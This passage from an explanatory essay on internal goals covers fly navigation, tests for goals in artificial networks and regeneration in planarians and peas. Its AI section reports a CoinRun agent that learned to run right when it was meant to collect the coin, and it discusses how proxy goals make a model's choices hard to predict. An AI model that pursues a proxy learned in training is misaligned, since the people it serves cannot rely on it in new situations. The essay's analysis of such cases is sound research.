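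The long-lasting direction might come from the fly's wiring rather than from memory. Weisman and colleagues suggest that chance events during development could make the wiring in this part of each fly's brain slightly uneven, which would favour one direction for life. In the derivation of the turn signal, the terms that involved only the heading cancelled because the columns were evenly arranged. If the columns were uneven, the right and left totals could differ at some headings even without any goal input, and the fly would settle at a heading where they balanced. The preferred headings on each side do cancel in the wiring that Mussells Pires and colleagues used for their model, so any such unevenness would have to come from finer differences, such as the strengths of individual connections.

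A direction set like this would be a balance point. Uneven wiring could instead act earlier in the circuit, by determining where the FC2 bump rests when no recent experience has moved it. PFL3 cells would then compare the heading with a target signal as usual, even though the fly had never learned that target. Silencing the FC2 cells in a fly that had kept one bearing for a week would help distinguish these possibilities. If the fly still kept its bearing, the direction could not depend on FC2 activity.

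All of this evidence comes from tethered flies in very simple surroundings, and many of them were hungry or overheated. They chose which way to walk but never how far. Mussells Pires and colleagues speculate that the same circuit steers insects toward particular places, such as a nest or a feeder, but to reach a place, a freely moving fly would also need to know when to stop.

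## Testing artificial neural networks for internal goals

Researchers can record and change the activity of every unit in an artificial neural network, which nobody can yet do in a fly. Even so, much of the work on whether networks have goals starts from behaviour, because a network may contain billions of numbers and researchers need some idea of what the goal might be before they search for it.

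### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. A system scores highly for a goal if we can predict its choices much better than chance by assuming that it pursues that goal.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes that way 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

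1. Write the supposed goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each possible level of success, find the behaviour that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. Here, that is a mouse that goes toward the cheese with some fixed probability.
3. Choose the one that best predicts the real mouse, which is the one with a probability of 0.8.
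4. Take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves, and subtract the same average for a coin toss.

The result is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a minus sign for such cases.)

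The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for the goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a corner of a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, a perfect agent's score fell, because success was more likely to be accidental.

Like Powers's test, the score cannot distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. It also depends heavily on the choice of outcome. A robot that always turns left gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to turn left. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. The score also misses goals that cannot be reached, as with the cat at the empty mousehole. A mouse in a grid without cheese scores 0 for cheese however carefully it searches, because none of its moves affects whether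 it gets any.

### Goals that coincide in training

A 2022 experiment shows how a high score can mislead. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and going right were the same behaviour, and an observer would have given the agent the same score for either goal. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

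Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved how little an observer can sometimes infer about a system's choices in a new situation. They assume that the system chooses whatever its model of the world predicts will work best, that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment, and that the observer can see what counts as success.

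Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two of the five types already had that level in training, so the observer knows how they respond. Nobody has seen how the other three would respond at that level, and the AI might have either of these models:

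| Types of patient | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| The two already at that level | 1 | 2 |
| The other three, on the first model | 0 | 2 |
| The other three, on the second model | 3 | 0 |

Under the first model, B helps four types and A helps one, so the AI will choose B. Under the second, A helps four and B helps two, so the AI will choose A. Both models fit everything that happened in training, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

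The training data sometimes rule out a choice, and Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for this when the observer knows what has changed. If the AI learns only that something has changed, and the observer has no information about how, the data cannot rule out any choice.

All this assumes that the AI has the goal the observer thinks it has. If it has learned to pursue a *proxy*, something that only coincided with success in training, the observer can infer nothing about its choices in a new environment without assuming some relation between the proxy and the real outcome. Suppose that when the real outcome is good, the proxy agrees with it at least 90 per cent of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, the observer's lower bound on how much more the AI values B than A is then −0.64, compared with −0.4 if she knew its goal. She could rule out A only if the bound were above zero.

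These limits apply to predictions from old behaviour. An observer can often do better by running the system in a new environment, as the CoinRun researchers did. Bellot and colleagues show that correct predictions in several environments narrow the range of models an AI could have. But one new test rarely leaves only one explanation. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just running right.

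When we don't know what a system believes, its behaviour has more possible explanations. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who may avoid a place because they prefer another or because they believe the first is closed.

### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI with public weights, and then examined its internal representations. They showed the model the whole maze as a grid of text symbols, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for walls, and asked it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out some reasoning, chose one move, and then received the updated grid.

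The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense labyrinths. The model made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes. It did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze or swapped its start and goal, so its success did not depend on a preference for one direction, such as the CoinRun agent had.

The researchers then added a key. In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In other mazes they removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves took it toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

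Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it learned about games in training. The prompt may also have encouraged this association. Even when there was no door, the instructions stated that keys open doors and that the model must fetch the key before opening one. The detours might therefore come from an attraction to keys or from a mistaken belief that it needed this one. Behaviour in these mazes doesn't distinguish the two, which is a reason to look at the model's internal activity.

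### Decoding a map of the maze

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every token. Arghal and colleagues recorded these numbers at the markers just before and just after the model's reasoning. They then trained *probes*, classifiers that predict a property from internal activity. Each probe used the recorded numbers and the coordinates of one square to predict whether that square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor.

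On 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe (a small neural network) identified 75.7 per cent of the squares correctly from activity before the reasoning. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, identified 39.1 per cent. The non-linear probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even on the largest grids.

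Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the maze non-linearly. The gap between the linear and non-linear probes is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The linear probe adds separate contributions from the activity and the coordinates, so a change in the activity shifts the score for "goal" by the same amount in every square. Such a probe would be poor at placing the goal at the top left of one maze and the bottom right of another, however simply the model encoded its position. Linear probes did about as well as non-linear ones at decoding the distance to the goal, which doesn't require coordinates.

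Either way, the map represents the environment and does not yet represent a goal, because a model instructed to avoid G would also need to represent G's location.

The researchers next tested whether the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the decoded map. Someone who takes a wrong turn because her map is wrong may still be trying to reach the right place. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been among the best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

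This inference needs a comparison with chance. In an open grid with the goal above and to the right, two of the four moves are equally good, so a move that is wrong on one map can easily be right on another. A useful baseline would be the number of mistakes that fit a map decoded from an unrelated maze.

There is also evidence in the other direction. Arghal and colleagues report how often a move that looked wrong on the decoded map was right in the real maze. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 moves:

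| Grid | Mistakes in the real maze | Of these, right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map | Of these, right in the real maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 27 | 13 | 99 | 86 |
| 15 × 15 | 213 | 128 | 215 | 131 |

On the small grids, the decoded map accounts for 13 mistakes, but following it would have led the model to make mistakes on 86 moves that it got right. On the largest grids, the two numbers are almost equal. So the model must have had better information than the probe recovered, at least on the small grids.

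Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to their method of choosing a single square for the goal from a blurred map. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, more of the moves fitted the decoded maps than the real maze. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to fit.

Other probes tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activity. The best one got the next move right 66 per cent of the time after the reasoning, compared with 42 per cent before it. For sequences of five moves or more, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, though the best probe got all of the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time. (Random guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time.)

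### Changing what the probes can read

To find out whether the model uses this activity, Arghal and colleagues tried *activation patching*. They ran the model on two 7 × 7 mazes that required different moves but differed only in the position of the goal or of the model. They then copied activity from one run into the other and checked whether the model's move changed.

They made these changes at the markers before and after the reasoning, at all the tokens that described the maze, or at only those for the altered squares. Patching a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 runs, including those that patched layer 15 at the marker before the reasoning, which supplied the activity for most of the decoded maps.

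Patching every layer at once changed the move, but only at the tokens describing the maze or at the token immediately before the answer. Neither result is surprising. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's symbols is much like giving it a different grid, just as putting a lamp beside a thermostat changes the temperature it measures. Replacing everything just before the answer is more like operating the boiler's switch by hand. Patching can therefore change the model's move without locating a stored target.

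A probe can read a state that has no influence on behaviour. Suppose a thermostat's display gets its signal from the temperature sensor but isn't connected to the boiler's switch. The display shows the temperature, but tampering with the display doesn't affect the heating. The map at the markers may also have no influence on the model's behaviour, because the model can still use the tokens that describe the maze while it reasons and when it answers.

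A network may also use a state even though changing it has no effect. Suppose a thermostat has three sensors and the boiler follows whichever two agree. Tampering with one sensor changes nothing, although all three are connected to the boiler. Arghal and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that the relevant information is spread across layers. Their results also fit the possibility that the network doesn't use the state.

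The timing of the patches also matters. After a patch at the marker before the reasoning, the model could still work out its move from the unchanged grid. By the marker after the reasoning, the model had usually written down its chosen move, and the patch did not change that text.

The experiments therefore show that successful decoding isn't enough to establish that a model has an internal goal, particularly with a non-linear probe, which may compute something that the model never computes. They don't rule out that the model has such a goal.

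### A network that follows an edited plan

Interventions have worked much better on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It is a recurrent network, which carries internal activity over from one step to the next. Nobody had given it a planning procedure or an explicit model of the game's rules.

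The network's activity is arranged in a grid that matches the 8 × 8 board. For each square, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that these events would never happen. They were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone, so they were not just computing the solutions from the board.

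The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when an obvious route was blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one that worked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network time for extra computation.

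Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. To the activity for squares on the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that led along it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The success rates, in per cent, were:

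| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's pattern | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random pattern | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Results with random patterns varied widely, but the probes' patterns did better in every layer. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) also changed the behaviour of a recurrent Sokoban network by intervening on its plans.

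The edits show that the network uses these states, but it is less certain that every edit changed a plan. Adding "never" to the short route might instead have changed the network's representation of the board, as if a wall had been put there. The decoded arrows favour Bush and colleagues' interpretation that the plan changed, since after an edit they showed a new route along the long path.

A planned route is an internal state that guides the network's moves before the route exists on the board, much as a fly steers by a direction it is not yet facing. But the network still solved the level after a successful edit, so the edit changed its route without changing its goal. The study did not find a state that represents having all the boxes on their targets. There may be no such state, because the aim of Sokoban is the same in every level, and training could have built that aim into the network's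 fixed connections, as Watt built a speed into the lengths of the governor's rods.

### Whether networks encode goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the search for encoded goals is misguided. They claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a particular way of modelling a system fits that system.

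One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. Another is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese itself. They also argue that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe has no common pattern to find.

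Rajcic and Søgaard support the last argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used a second classifier to predict from each network's raw weights which task the network had learned. Both linear and non-linear versions of this classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals "are not directly encoded".

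The experiment cannot support such a broad conclusion. Weights are the fixed strengths of a network's connections. Researchers who look for goals in flies or Sokoban networks instead study activity, which changes with the situation. The difference matters even in a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose one task is to multiply by 6 and the other by −6. Weights of 2 and 3 perform the first task, and so do −2 and −3. Weights of 2 and −3 perform the second, and so do −2 and 3. No weighted sum of the two weights separates the tasks, so a linear probe of the weights cannot tell them apart. But the network's output for an input of 1 is 6 on the first task and −6 on the second, so the output identifies the task.

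A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the two weights, but the pattern is harder to find in larger networks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Ten such units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

The networks in the experiment also had no goals in the relevant sense, because they only sorted points and did not act on anything or correct for disturbances. If a classifier cannot identify from the weights which points a network learned to sort, that is weak evidence about whether an agent has an internal state that guides it to a place.

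Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment was partly a response to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on network activity. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned a language model on maths problems in two ways. In one, training corrected the model on every token of a solution, and in the other, on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. They treated the second as a rough analogue of pursuing a distant reward. A classifier trained on one set of problems could still tell the two kinds of model apart on another set.

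This shows that a probe can detect a trace of how a model was trained. The trace may not be a goal, because both kinds of model learned to solve maths problems and the link between sparse corrections and goals is an assumption. Xu and Rivera's classifier also doesn't identify which goal a model has.

The argument about different mechanisms is sound, but it is a reason to doubt that one detector could find goals in every system, not that the systems have goals. An electronic thermostat stores a target of 20 degrees as a number, while a mechanical one stores it as the position of a contact. A classifier trained on photographs of mechanical thermostats would be useless on electronic ones. An engineer could still find where each kind stores its target by changing parts until the room settled at a different temperature.

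The argument about fine description is harder to dismiss, because experiments can narrow the possibilities, for example by offering the mouse a yellow block, but cannot test every description of what it wants. It is therefore safer to say what a state steers a system toward under the conditions tested than to name the goal in everyday terms. The mouse that follows yellow still has an internal state that determines where it goes, whether or not "cheese" is the right name for its goal.

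Rajcic and Søgaard also cite recordings by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) as evidence that mice can reach a goal by tracking their progress through a task, without representing the goal explicitly. Something similar could be true of GPT-OSS-20B, since the probes could partly decode the distance to the goal. A signal for the remaining distance is more like an error signal than a stored target.

Researchers could look for a stored target in a language model by keeping the maze the same and changing the instruction. The maze might contain both a G and a K, and they could tell the model to reach G in some runs and K in others. The model's map of the maze should be the same in both, so any state that differs is a candidate for the target. They could then copy that state from a K run into a run on a different maze, where the letters are in new positions and the instruction is to reach G. If the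 model headed for the K in its new position, the copied state would have changed where the model was going without changing its map. If it headed for where the K was in the first maze, the state would have carried a location or a route instead.

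## Self-correction in organisms without neurons

A planarian flatworm that loses its head and tail can grow both back. Regrowth takes weeks, whereas a fly turns back to its course within moments, but the same questions apply. Does something inside the worm store the form it returns to, and would changing what is stored change the form that grows back? Bacteria, which have no neurons, also correct themselves, although their baseline activity comes from opposing enzymes rather than a stored target.

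Planarians have neurons, including a small brain, but they are a useful case because many other kinds of cell help to rebuild the body, and because a piece of the trunk can grow a new head without the brain.

### How a cut worm regains its form

Biologists have cut planarians in almost every conceivable way, and most cuts result in a complete worm, according to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*. A piece from the middle grows a head at its front wound and a tail at its rear wound. The old tissue changes its proportions to fit the smaller body, and then growth stops.

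A regenerating worm does more than return passively to a state, as a ball does in a bowl. In the main experiments described here, the worms had eaten nothing for at least a week and received no food while they regenerated, so the energy and material came from their own bodies. They also reach the same form from different starting points, growing a head or a tail depending on which is missing.

Electrical signals partly determine what grows at a wound. Every living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside usually negative. A cell is *depolarised* if this voltage is closer to zero than usual, and *hyperpolarised* if further from zero. Channels called *gap junctions* connect neighbouring cells and let charged atoms pass between them, so connected cells tend toward similar voltages. In a normal planarian, the surface of the head is depolarised compared with the tail.

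### Worms that regrow two heads

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) briefly disturbed these signals. They cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the trunks for two or three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. They then moved the trunks to plain water, where octanol washes out of the tissue within a day.

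Three weeks after the cut, 25 per cent of nearly 600 worms had a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and about 3 per cent had grown into eyeless shapes. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first operation, 23 per cent grew two heads. The researchers had at first assumed that the drug had not affected these worms. Durant and colleagues call such worms "cryptic" because their anatomy does not reveal the change.

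They also tried a second drug, SCH-28080, which blocks an ion pump and hyperpolarises the tissue. The results of all the later cuts were:

| Worms before the cut | Liquid after the cut | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100% grew two heads | 100 |
| Cryptic | Plain water | 23% grew two heads | 155 |
| Cryptic | Octanol again | 24.5% grew two heads | 439 |
| Cryptic | SCH-28080 | 1% grew two heads | 100 |
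| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% grew one head and a tail | 102 |

The two-headed worms that SCH-28080 returned to normal stayed normal through at least four more rounds of cutting. Both drugs therefore caused changes that lasted long after treatment.

### A changed worm in a normal body

The cryptic worms are better evidence about storage than the two-headed worms, although they are less striking. A two-headed worm's trunk lies between two heads, so when both are cut off, the tissue near the two wounds may be much the same. Both heads might grow back because the tissue at each end is the kind that grows a head. In that case, the body itself would preserve the form.

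A two-headed body does not always pass on its form, however. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* reports on a microscopic flatworm in which the descendants of six two-headed animals all had one head. (The evidence is thin where it matters most, because only three of the middle pieces survived.)

The visible anatomy of cryptic worms cannot explain the second head. Durant and colleagues found a normal tail, where a tail marker gene was normally active and none of the head genes they tested were active. Dividing stem cells also had their usual distribution. A voltage-sensitive dye did reveal a difference in cryptic worms that later grew two heads, which had a depolarised region at the tail as well as at the head.

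A cryptic worm has one head, but something in it makes it likely to grow a second when it is next cut. The state that affects its future form is therefore separate from its present form. This resembles the experiment that separated a fly's goal from its heading.

It is less clear what that state specifies, but an individual cryptic worm does not seem to have a definite setting for either one head or two. Two pieces of the same worm can turn out differently, and when one-headed worms were cut again, about a quarter grew two heads in each later round. At that rate, about 24 per cent (0.75⁵) of a cryptic population would still have one head after five cuts. If 23 per cent of the worms had been set to grow two heads and the rest one, the first cut would have sorted them, and cutting the one-headed worms again would have produced no more two-headed ones.

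The voltage measurements do not remove this uncertainty. Durant and colleagues concentrated on worms that went on to grow two heads, so it is unclear whether the other cryptic worms also had depolarised tails. If they did, a depolarised tail makes the outcome unpredictable but does not determine it. The dye also shows voltage only in roughly the outermost 50 micrometres of the body.

The experiments also do not rule out a contribution from neurons. Nerve cords run the length of the worm, so a trunk without a brain still contains them. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that drugs acting on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine, which neurons use to send signals, can also produce headless or two-headed worms. But other cells can use these chemicals too, so this result does not show that neurons are responsible.

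### A rewritable target or a tissue with two stable states

Michael Levin, a biologist whose laboratory ran the experiments, thinks the worm's tissue stores a target that an experimenter can rewrite. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he describes the form a worm regenerates as "the setpoint for anatomical homeostasis". In *Bioelectric networks*, he says an electrical circuit has a default setting of one head, which an experimenter can change to two. He compares this to how neuroscientists have implanted false memories in animals.

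Levin's other examples include deer antlers. If a deer injures a branch of its antler, an extra point may grow at the same place in later years, even though the deer has shed the injured antler. Cells in the scalp must retain some trace of where the injury was.

*Bistability of Somatic Pattern Memories* (Pezzulo, LaPalme, Levin and colleagues, 2019) describes regeneration as error correction, in which cells reduce the difference between the body's present form and a stored one, and stop once it is gone. It cites experiments on tadpoles whose facial organs were in the wrong places. They moved along unusual paths until the animals had normal frog faces, so the organs were not just following a fixed sequence of movements. This does not require a stored picture of a face, though, because each organ could instead have moved until it had the right neighbours.

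A simpler explanation for the worms is that their tissue has two stable electrical states. Let x describe the voltage at one end of a fragment, on a scale where −1 is typical of a tail and 1 is typical of a head. Suppose it changes according to

dx/dt = x − x³

The voltage, x, is steady at both −1 and 1. If something pushes it from 1 to 0.8, its rate of change, x − x³, is 0.8 − 0.51 = 0.29, so it rises back toward 1. If a drug pushes it from −1 to 0.2, the rate is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, so it keeps rising to 1 and stays there after the drug has gone. The brief disturbance has changed where the system settles, and nothing has compared x with a target.

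Real cells could behave in this way. *Bioelectric memory*, a modelling study by Levin and a colleague, shows how particular ion channels could give a cell two stable voltages. Pezzulo and colleagues also report that voltages can last in living worms. They kept intact planarians for three days in a chemical that depolarises cells, and the worms were still depolarised after three weeks in plain water. (The paper says that the change grew stronger between the first and third weeks, but it also reports no significant difference between them.)

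According to *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, brief octanol treatment can make the planarian *Girardia dorotocephala* grow heads shaped like those of three other species. This range of shapes is hard to explain with a simple two-way switch, but a tissue with several stable states could produce it.

A system with two stable states could still store a target. An electronic thermostat, for example, can store its setting in memory circuits that have two stable states. Whether a state is a stored target depends on how the rest of the system uses it. If cells at a wound build a head wherever the tissue is depolarised, the voltage controls each end separately, and no state need represent a two-headed worm. For the state to be a stored target, something must also compare it with the body's actual form.

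Durant and colleagues' own model doesn't require that comparison. They suppose that a signal normally travels from the front of the worm to the rear and makes the rear wound grow a tail. Octanol interrupts the signal, so the processes that build heads and tails compete at the rear wound, and either can win unpredictably. If a tail wins, it is depolarised and blocks the signal from then on, which leaves the worm cryptic. Hyperpolarising the tail lets the signal through again. The researchers call the signal a "pattern memory", but in the model it works by suppressing the wrong outcome.

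The drug experiments fit this model at least as well as they fit the idea of a rewritable number of heads. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that SCH-28080 can stop fragments of normal worms from growing any head. The drug therefore seems to suppress head growth rather than set the number of heads to one.

So planarians have a lasting state that experimenters can change and that influences what they regrow. By the function-based standard, the voltage at a wound might represent "head here" to the cells that respond to it, a much simpler content than a plan of the whole body. Stronger evidence for Levin's reading would come from measuring the voltages of many cryptic fragments just after cutting. If one pattern reliably came before two heads and another before one head, researchers could impose each pattern and see whether nearly every fragment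 grew the corresponding form. They would still have to show that cells compare the pattern with the body.

### Peas that reach for a pole

Plants have no neurons. As a pea plant grows, its tendrils sweep round in loops, and if a pole is nearby, they bend toward it and wrap around it. In *Motor cognition in plants*, Bonato, Castiello and colleagues (2024) review studies in which their laboratory tracked the tendrils with pairs of infrared cameras.

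The tendrils move differently toward thick and thin poles, and they adjust before touching them. In *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness*, the tendrils took about 27 hours to reach a thick pole and 19 to reach a thin one. Their top speed was 12 millimetres a minute toward the thick pole and 14 toward the thin one. The differences in time and speed were only modestly significant (P = 0.042 and 0.023, respectively). When a plant had a choice of poles, it tended to go to the thinner one.

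The information seems to come from the roots. When the researchers raised a pole so that it did not reach into the soil, the plants failed to find it. When a pole was thin below ground and thick above, the tendrils approached it much as they would a thin pole.

Like the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, the mismatched pole reveals an internal measurement, in this case of the pole's thickness, but not a stored target. The reverse case is harder to explain. When the pole was thick below ground and thin above, the tendrils moved no differently than they did toward a thin pole. Bonato and colleagues suggest that a movement planned for a thick pole is easy to adapt to a thin one. This may be right, but then the roots' measurement does not always determine how the tendrils move.

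Bonato and colleagues describe the movements of pea tendrils as intentional. When two plants shared a pot with one pole, their tendrils moved differently from those of a plant on its own. The plant that reached the pole moved faster, while the other turned away. Two plants without a pole bent toward each other and intertwined, which the researchers interpret as a joint action with a shared goal. These results show that peas respond to their neighbours, but they are weak evidence of intention, because the intention is inferred only from the movement. In experiments with people, the experimenter can ask for a cooperative or a competitive action and so has separate evidence of the intention.

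Bonato and colleagues argue that plants set goals and control their behaviour without needing an internal representation. In their view, changes in the surroundings shift the plant's "homeostasis settings", and the plant then acts to stay within them. They consider this process cognitive but not representational, though they allow that plants might form some kind of representation through networks of cells or chemical reactions.

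Their position is unclear. They define a motor intention as something that represents a goal and the means of reaching it, so a plant with motor intentions would have representations after all. The "settings" are also ambiguous. They could be stored targets or only balance points, and filming the tendrils cannot show which.

A useful test would be to pull out a pole after a tendril has begun to bend toward it. If the tendril went back to circling, a continuing signal from the pole could explain its approach. If it kept heading for the empty spot, as a displaced ant runs to where its nest would have been, something in the plant would have retained the direction. Growth already under way might carry the tendril on for a while, so researchers would also need to push it aside and see whether it corrected its course.

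In *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants*, Guerra, Bruno and colleagues (2024) suggest that a pea plant gathers information through the movements of successive leaves and uses it to direct its final approach to a pole. If so, the plant must store something between these movements. It could store the direction to the pole, or just a change in how strongly later tendrils respond to the pole.

### The case for basal cognition and the case against

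Research on planarians and peas is part of a wider programme called *basal cognition*, which looks for the origins of cognition in simple organisms, many of which have no neurons. Its supporters treat cognition as a set of capacities that help an organism survive. In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) say that Pamela Lyon and her colleagues based their list of these capacities on what bacteria can do. The list includes perception, memory, learning, decision-making and anticipation.

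The main argument for the programme is evolutionary. Organisms without brains also have to find food and avoid danger, and *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, points out that complex cognition must have evolved from something simpler. Levin also argues from shared mechanisms. *On Having No Head* describes evidence that the ion channels, gap junctions and neurotransmitters that brains depend on also help to shape developing bodies.

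However, shared parts do not establish shared cognition. Ion channels and gap junctions also coordinate the heartbeat, which most people would not call cognitive. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report a related objection from the philosopher Carrie Figdor, that the same feedback model may fit a bacterium and an animal but leave out how their abilities are related, either by evolution or conceptually. This objection is serious because a bead between two springs can obey the same equation as a person holding a cursor steady.

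Other critics, including Loy and colleagues, doubt that "learning" and "memory" in organisms without neurons resemble what psychologists study under those names. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims answer with a comparison from embryology. In 1963 the biologist Ernst Mayr thought it futile to look for corresponding genes in distantly related animals. Two decades later, researchers found that genes that lay out a fly's body from head to tail have counterparts across much of the animal kingdom. They did so without an agreed definition of "development".

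This is a good reason to keep looking for common mechanisms, but not a reason to expect success. The gene researchers could compare DNA sequences, which gave them evidence of common ancestry that did not depend on what they called the genes. Researchers on basal cognition need a similar check. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims caution that finding a common mechanism is only a first step.

The argument about plants has often been about consciousness rather than internal goals. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* replies to two papers that deny plants are conscious, one by Lincoln Taiz and colleagues (2019) and the other, *Debunking a myth*, by Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020). It concedes that plants have no anatomical brain but argues that they might have something that does the same job. It cites the physicist J. C. Bose, who reported electrical impulses travelling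 through plant tissue at 12 to 40 centimetres a second. Such impulses show that plants can send signals quickly, but not that the signals do the work of a brain.

Mallatt and colleagues argue that plants react to stimuli as they meet them, and that their electrical signals serve immediate physiological needs. But according to *Plant emotion revisited*, they accept that all organisms behave in goal-directed ways and deny only that such behaviour proves consciousness. They could therefore agree with Bonato and colleagues that a pea pursues a pole without representing it. Pulling out the pole would help test whether plants react only to present stimuli, but if the pea kept moving toward the empty spot, that would not show that it feels anything.

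### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Levin's group reported that one of 15 planarian fragments sent into space had grown two heads. Sluys and Stocchino (2017) objected in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* that two-headed worms also arise spontaneously on Earth. Levin's group replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* that most of the older reports concerned other species. They had estimated in *Planarian regeneration in space* that about 15,000 untreated worms had passed through their laboratory in five years without one growing two heads. Independent counts could establish how often untreated worms of the same species grow two heads. That rate would matter more for interpreting the single worm from space than for the octanol experiments, in which a quarter of several hundred worms grew two heads.

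Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The philosopher Fred Adams holds that cognition requires mental states with a particular kind of representational content. He could accept that planarians store a rewritable body plan and still deny that their regeneration is cognitive, if the plan lacked that kind of content. Bonato and colleagues could still call peas cognitive even if peas turned out to store no target, because their definition requires only that an organism explore its surroundings and flexibly regulate its behaviour to meet its needs.

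*Is Empiricism Empirically False?* suggests that "cognition" may not need a single definition, since biologists manage without one for "life". Researchers can use the word differently for different purposes, but they have to say which capacity they mean. "The worm remembers two heads" could mean that a change in voltage lasts after the drug that caused it is gone, that the voltage affects what grows after the next cut, or that cells compare their body with a stored plan. The experiments on planarians give good evidence for the first two claims but not the third.

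## How neural evidence bears on attributing primitive cognition

People often cite a fly's brain as evidence that it has goals, and a pea plant's lack of a nervous system as a reason to doubt that it pursues anything. They may be treating neurons as a requirement for cognition, as a sign that makes cognition more likely, or only as the place to look for the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour.

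### Requirement, sign, or place to look

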